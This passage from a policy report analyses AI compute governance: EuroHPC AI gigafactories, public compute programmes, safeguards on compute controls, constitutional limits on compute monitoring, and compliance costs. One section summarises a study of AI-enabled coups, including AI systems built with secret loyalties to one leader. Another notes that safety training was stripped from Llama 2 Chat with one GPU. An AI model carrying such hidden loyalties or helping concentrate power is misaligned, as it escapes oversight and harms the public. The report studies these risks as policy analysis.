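The EU's programme is nominally the largest. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which oversees 19 "AI factories". These combine access to a supercomputer with free help for start-ups and small companies. Another 13 "antennas" offer similar support. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for machine time in regular rounds.

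EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists Alice Recoque in France among 12 supercomputers already deployed. But EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published in November, gives 2027 as the expected date for that machine. The most powerful one now running is JUPITER in Germany, which is among the ten fastest in the world. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that some of the AI factories were still under construction.

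Gigafactories are supposed to be three to four times as large as JUPITER. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes and two phases for them.

| | Four medium gigafactories | Three large gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | At least 25,000 each | At least 40,000 each |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Chips in phase 2 | At least 75,000 each | At least 100,000 each |
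| Further EU money in phase 2 | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |

Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. Only the €1 billion of EU money for phase 1 is certain, because the other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Private consortia would build and own the sites, at an estimated €4–5 billion or more each. The EU's share may not exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment.

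The public money buys computing time over five years, so it is closer to a large advance order than a grant. How much time it buys depends on the price. For a large gigafactory in phase 1, the EU and national contributions come to €400 million. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, the public share would be:

400 million ÷ 2 = 200 million chip-hours

40,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 1,752 million chip-hours available

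200 ÷ 1,752 = 11%

At €4 an hour it would be 6%. The consortium sells the rest commercially.

No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU opened bidding on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, which it then moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived, though this may mean little three weeks before a deadline. Bidders for the medium sites now have until 4 February 2027 so that countries can finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November the deadline for the large sites moved again, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

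### Public machines against a private data centre

Isambard-AI would need almost two years for the 94 million H100-hours that a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes at 30% utilisation:

94,000,000 ÷ 5,448 ÷ 24 = 719 days

The largest machine listed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* was Colossus in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and had 200,000 H100-class chips in March 2025:

94,000,000 ÷ 200,000 ÷ 24 = 20 days

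| Machine | H100-equivalents | Days at 30% utilisation | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 719 | 539 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 163 | 122 |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 20 | 15 |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 (planned) | 40,000 | 98 | 73 |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 (planned) | 100,000 | 39 | 29 |

Companies have since built larger data centres, so the gap in late 2026 is wider than the table shows. A gigafactory that met only the minimum and reached its full size around 2030 would have half the computing power that xAI had at one site in 2025.

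Frontier training runs now also exceed 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier for GPT-6 Astra, repeating its training would take about four years on JUPITER and nearly 18 on Isambard-AI. All these figures assume that one project has the whole machine, but a public machine is meant to serve many. Britain's largest awards, of a million GPU-hours, would cover about 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

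A million hours is still enough for serious work. It is over a third of what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The largest Innovator award, 150,000 hours, is about what the company used to turn V3 into R1.

### What public compute could change

Sastry and colleagues list two aims for this kind of allocation: to advance beneficial uses of AI ahead of harmful ones, and to spread AI development more widely within and between countries.

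One argument for publicly funded computers is that they spread power. A university without its own chips has to ask a company for access, and the company can refuse a project that might embarrass it or attach conditions to publication. A public computer gives critics and small competitors an alternative.

BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released openly in 2022, shows that this can work. They trained its 176 billion weights on about 350 billion tokens, using a French public supercomputer:

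6 × 176 billion × 350 billion = 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the language model BLOOM would take about 345,000 H100-hours today, roughly a third of the largest British award of computing time. BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, so it widened access to the technology but did not change who led the field.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats NAIRR and EuroHPC as commons, meaning resources that their users manage together. Its criteria come from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation water without ruining them. One of her principles is that the people affected by the rules can help to change them. Public compute seems to meet this principle only weakly, because a funding agency or ministry usually decides who gets computing time. The programmes therefore move some decisions away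 from companies, mostly to the state.

These subsidies also do little for the countries with no data centres on Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's map, because they mainly spread compute within places that already have some. AIRR accepts only projects in the UK, and the gigafactories will serve residents of participating states.

Safety research is a promising use of public computing power because companies have less reason to pay for work they can't sell, and much of it needs little compute. Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat took one GPU, and studying how to prevent that might not take many more. NAIRR named safe and trustworthy AI among its first priorities. But the NSF counts projects, and that count doesn't show how many of them made AI safer. Some safety research also needs the weights of frontier models, which a public computer can't supply.

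### The same suppliers, and governments choosing winners

Public programmes buy from the companies that already dominate the market. AIRR's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the gigafactories will still use American chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them, according to a copy of its announcement published by CDE Almería. In Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's terms, Europe would control the territory and perhaps the operator, but not the supply of chips, so a change in American export policy could still affect what it can buy.

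Some of the money is meant to reduce this dependence. Of the £750 million for Britain's next machine, £400 million is for specialised hardware, including a £150 million commitment to buy novel inference chips. Such an advance order can help a small chip designer survive until it has other customers. European bidders may add European-designed chips in phase 2 and must have a European-controlled software system running within four years of opening. These measures are reasonable, but the designs still have to perform well enough for customers to want them.

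The role of the big cloud companies is more contentious. In March 2026 the German AI industry association, KI Bundesverband (2026), asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium dominated by a non-European cloud giant. The final terms partly meet this request. European owners must control the company that leads each gigafactory, but American cloud companies can be "anchor customers", which commit in advance to renting a large part of the site. They may run their part without meeting all the rules that protect European control over data. This exception makes a site easier to finance, but it could also leave the companies that least need support in control of much of a publicly supported machine.

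The operator must still screen every user, including the customers of those cloud companies, and a public body will monitor what types of user the site serves. This amounts to customer checks in Europe, with some of the same loss of commercial privacy.

Governments also choose who benefits. Britain reserves its largest awards for its own priorities, and its compute roadmap calls for more of this. An official can easily favour a fashionable field over a neglected one, or a safe project over a critical one. The partial lottery sensibly protects applications in the middle tier, but political preference could matter most in the largest awards. Markets also allocate computing time selectively, by ability to pay, so a subsidy that ignored price and had no priorities would still need some way to ration it.

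### Money, electricity and procurement

The method is ready. Thousands of people have used NAIRR, and public supercomputers existed long before the current interest in AI. Governments are limited in how much they can build and how quickly.

Money is tightest in the EU, where the planned public contribution has fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. Private investors are supposed to add more than €20 billion, but some doubt that there will be enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's anonymous interviews, reports that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The article also criticises a requirement to divide capacity equally between training and running models. That seems to be a misreading of the tender, which applies a 50/50 split only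 to the computing time that governments buy from medium sites, and divides that time between development platforms and ready-made AI services.

The worry about weak demand is harder to dismiss, although 77 groups expressed interest in an earlier round. If the consortia attract fewer customers than they expect, the public advance order will cover only a small part of their costs.

A large gigafactory must be able to supply 150 megawatts by phase 2, and grid connections on that scale can take years. Portugal has therefore reserved up to 260 megavolt-amperes (roughly 260 megawatts) for its bid before knowing whether it will win. Britain made the availability of power one of the main considerations in choosing a host for its next machine.

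Procurement adds delays because several governments and companies have to agree before anyone can order chips. In Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, Virkkunen called the postponements very regrettable and hoped projects could start within a year. Consortia then have up to 18 months after signing to open. If they signed in December 2027, phase 1 could begin as late as June 2029, more than four years after the Commission announced the plan.

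## Safeguards for privacy, markets and the balance of power

Most compute measures let officials monitor, delay or block computing that someone wants to do. Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards against the abuse of that power and ask other researchers to develop them further. At least two measures already in force do not meet them.

### The five safeguards applied to current measures

Governments should leave ordinary computing and small AI projects alone. AI chips are rare enough to make this practical. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. The November 2026 rule on rented chips mostly leaves small users alone, because private individuals don't rent anything near the 757 H100s that it allows without a licence. But chip sellers must still keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, according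 to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A large operator that rents 50 chips to a Chinese company therefore still has paperwork to do, even though it doesn't need a licence.

When a control touches personal or confidential information, the regulator should collect as little as possible and limit who can see it. Ideally, it would learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent in "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm a fact about a warhead without seeing its design. The proposed audits of companies' chip use do not yet meet this standard, because the auditor would read detailed job logs. Rerunning a sample of jobs out of the auditor's sight would come closer, but nobody has shown that this works across a whole company.

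Most regulation penalises harm after it happens, for example with a fine. Sastry and colleagues would use compute controls to prevent harm only when it would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, such as a catastrophe. A chip that stops working altogether when its licence expires fails this test because it would stop harmless work as well as dangerous training. A chip that still permits some uses without a licence comes much closer to meeting it.

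Regulators should also review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. The American rules on dangerous pathogens, which the paper cites as a model, require a review only every two years. The EU's compute threshold meets neither standard, and the Commission has yet to revise it. California comes closer to annual review, since SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

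Every control needs limits, preferably set by statute. Substantive limits restrict what information officials can demand, whom they can demand it from, and which controls they can impose. Procedural limits include public consultation, whistleblower protection, internal watchdogs, published reports and court review. The November rule is weak on procedure. BIS accepted comments only after the rule took effect, and National Law Review notes that its new reading of the 2023 rule may surprise many companies. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court.

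BIS had some reason to hurry, because a months-long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign long rental contracts before the rule was in place. But the need for speed does not justify reinterpreting a rule three years later.

### How control over compute concentrates power

Sastry and colleagues warn about concentrated power partly because centralised control has historically entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and produced bad economic decisions.

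The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule shows how licensing can strengthen companies as well as governments. It offered firms from the United States and certain allied countries a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), these firms had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries. They could put up to 7% in any one other country. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that limit would have been:

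1,000,000 × 7% = 70,000 H100s

The basic quota for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 chips, so one approved American cloud company could have owned more there than all the importers under the quota combined.

Countries without many chips have little influence over such rules. Ansari reports a distinction between the "Compute South", which is less able to shape how AI develops, and the "Compute Desert", which has few prospects of influencing AI through compute. Richer countries have complained too. France's AI Commission said that President Biden's executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing development abroad.

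But power can also become concentrated without government control, because a few companies own most of the chips. Sastry and colleagues see no sign that cloud companies use this position for political ends, though they compare it to social media companies' influence over public speech.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone attempting a coup has always needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group could seize power without them. The group might build systems loyal to one leader, build secret loyalties into widely used systems, or keep the most capable models to itself. Compute matters most in the last case, because whoever has the most chips can train the strongest models and run the most copies. The argument depends on AI replacing very many people in government and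 the armed forces, which is still a forecast.

The possible plotters include heads of state as well as company executives, so giving the government control of all the chips would not remove the danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share information about their models' capabilities and their use of compute, and give several independent groups access to powerful systems. These recommendations favour audits whose results go to several bodies over an off-switch controlled by one. An audit can expose a company that is secretly building power, but it does not let the auditor shut down anyone else's machines.

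### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient to misuse rather than restrict access to AI. Email filters, for example, can stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. They argue that restrictions would need increasingly intrusive enforcement as capable models become cheaper to build, and would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone.

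Sastry and colleagues accept part of this argument. They expect many risky capabilities to become available on hardware that no government can control. They want restrictions to give society time to develop defences first, using the more powerful chips that governments can control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions can provide much time, and worry that governments will keep them after they stop working.

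The choice depends largely on the harm. A bank can refund a fraud victim and improve its security, so there is little case for controlling chips to prevent fraud. A pandemic could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready, which makes a delay more valuable if the controls can cause one. Resilience also only partly addresses the concentration of power. Open models help small companies compete, but few of them can afford to train a frontier model.

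### Unreasonable searches and encrypted data

Governments also have to defend their measures in court. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify how companies use their chips, how the verifiers would protect what they learned, and whether the inspections would violate privacy rights or business secrets. They want chips to record only a few facts, such as whether training has crossed a threshold, and to leave out the training data. Their other example is a snapshot of the model's weights, but a hash would reveal much less of what is among a developer's most valuable secrets.

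They expect companies to resist even limited monitoring, much as Apple refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court settled whether the government could have forced Apple to help.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies American constitutional law to cloud companies. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak. The table shows how Lu thinks courts would probably treat different demands.

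| What the law demands from a cloud company | As a search | As compelled speech |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, payment details and chip-hours | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| A judgement on whether a model could be misused | Depends on what the company must inspect | Open to challenge |
| The contents of encrypted files | Probably protected | Open to challenge if the burden is heavy |
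| A new tool for breaking its own encryption | Protects the files it would open | Probably forbidden |

The difference between the first and third rows comes from a 1979 case, in which the Supreme Court held that the police did not need a warrant to obtain the numbers a suspect had dialled, because he had voluntarily given them to the telephone company. The ruling did not extend to what he said on the phone. Chip-hours resemble the dialled numbers, and encrypted training data resembles the conversation. But the Court has not decided whether encryption creates a right to privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that it does not, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language. His critics reply that anyone can learn a language, but outsiders cannot guess a good encryption key.

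The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company can usually search its own systems and report what it finds. This changes if a law compels the search. In a case about images of child abuse, a federal appeals court held that Google was not acting for the government, because the law required it to report images it knew about but did not require it to look for them. The 2024 draft rule on cloud customers was similar. A law that made cloud companies search for dangerous training runs could turn them into agents of the government, whose searches would have to meet constitutional standards.

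*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) relies on billing and usage records, which are also the records a regulator can demand with the least legal risk. But regulators can learn little about a job's purpose from them, so a regulator that demands only these records may miss the most dangerous work.

These protections do little for most people affected by the November rule. In 1990, the Supreme Court refused to apply the Fourth Amendment when American agents searched a foreign suspect's homes in Mexico. If a data centre operator hands over a Malaysian company's details, the company would mainly have to rely on Malaysian law.

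### Free-speech claims about code

Ordering a cloud company to write a decryption tool might count as forcing it to speak. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that prevented him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed that his source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the decision. Other courts have since protected code that expresses ideas, but not code that merely makes a machine work. Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption does both, because it carries out a public promise of privacy. The argument is plausible but untested, and several commentators think an order to change purely functional code raises no free-speech problem.

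Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, and that it does not cover hardware. A limit on chips should therefore survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a ban on publishing research. To keep research secret, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Scher works for MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so the paper's view that publication bans would be hard to defend goes against Scher's apparent interest.

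Scholars also disagree about whether the answers that AI models produce are protected speech. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) recounts that some attribute the speech to the programmers, while others think a sufficiently complex AI system might have rights of its own. The article rejects both positions. If courts did treat outputs as protected speech, companies could challenge a limit on inference as a limit on speech, but a limit on training would be easier to defend.

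### Trade secrets, personal data and agencies' powers

A regulator can demand trade secrets, but the law restricts what it can do with them. In a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that confidential data submitted to an agency could be the company's property. An agency that disclosed such data after promising secrecy might owe the company compensation. A law on compute reports should therefore specify what officials must keep secret. Compensation would not help a developer much once a rival had learned its training method.

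The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It usually does not cover a company's total chip-hours, but it does cover logs that name employees or contain customers' conversations. The November rule could create a problem in Europe, because checking who owns a customer may mean sending individual owners' names to an American chip seller, and the European data centre would need a valid legal basis for that transfer. Bernabei and colleagues note that the United States and the EU have long disagreed about data sharing and privacy.

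Privacy problems will grow if governments start regulating inference. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users much more directly than monitoring a training run. A request may contain a medical question or a draft of a political speech, while a training run's electricity use reveals nothing about any particular person.

American agencies also need authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to authorize an agency clearly before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need a new statute to require approval for AI models. They also warn that agencies' ordinary procedures may be too slow for AI. Relying on an older law instead can lead to disputes like the one over BIS's power to regulate rentals.

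Some states also want to limit when their own officials can restrict computing. Montana passed a "right to compute" law in 2025, and legislators in Ohio have proposed one. Such laws require restrictions to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which is close to what Sastry and colleagues recommend. But the laws don't bind the federal government, and a state legislature can usually make exceptions in later laws.

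### Compliance costs, lost sales and slower diffusion

Compliance costs, lost sales and slower diffusion need separate estimates. Slower diffusion means that people and businesses get useful AI later, or never.

The best figures are for lost sales, but revenue can overstate the loss. Losing its $17 billion in yearly revenue from China would cost Nvidia much less if it could sell the same factory output elsewhere, which is likely while AI chips are scarce. The $4.5 billion that Nvidia wrote off when the government stopped H20 sales is a better measure of actual loss, because the company had made those chips for Chinese customers.

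Slower diffusion could cost far more, but its size is mostly guesswork. Suppose AI would raise the output of a $30 trillion economy by 1%, and a rule delayed the whole gain by a year:

30 trillion × 1% = $300 billion

If the rule delayed only new frontier models, and these accounted for a tenth of the gain, the loss would be $30 billion. The loss could be even smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses take years to reorganise their work around a new technology, so most would not be ready to use the latest model anyway. That is a good reason to distinguish limits on frontier training, which may slow everyday use only a little, from limits on inference, which would restrict services people already use.

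Sastry and colleagues also warn that if one joint project developed all the most capable models, outsiders would need broad access to build products with them. Without that access, the economy would lose the many uses that a single organisation would never think of.

### Why fixed costs favour large firms

A company needs a system for checking customers and a lawyer who understands the rules, whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. Most of this cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.

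Suppose compliance costs a data centre operator $1.5 million a year plus $20 per chip. These are invented figures, and real costs will vary. If each operator keeps its H100s in constant use at $5.60 an hour, the costs are:

| Chips | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | $37 million | $1.52 million | 4.1% | 23 cents |
| 10,000 | $491 million | $1.7 million | 0.3% | 2 cents |
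| 100,000 | $4.9 billion | $3.5 million | 0.07% | 0.4 cents |

The largest operator spends more than twice as much on compliance as the smallest, but the smallest spends 57 times as large a share of its revenue. If both normally had a 10% profit margin, compliance would take about two-fifths of the small operator's profit and less than 1% of the large one's. The small operator could not pass the cost on to customers without charging more than its competitors.

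If the small operator's chips stood idle for 90 days while BIS considered a licence application, the operator would lose about $9 million in revenue, six times its yearly compliance cost.

Large firms may therefore support a costly rule partly because it hurts their smaller rivals more. Their support is a reason to look closely at who pays, though it doesn't make the rule a bad one. Governments can exempt small companies, as California does by applying its fullest duties only to companies above a revenue threshold. Exemptions work less well for customer checks, because a restricted buyer could switch to an exempt operator.

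Small operators could instead share a checking service. If 20 of them divided the fixed cost equally, each would pay about $90,000 a year, or 0.24% of its revenue. But the service would hold confidential information about all 20 operators' customers, making it a more attractive target for spies than any single operator.
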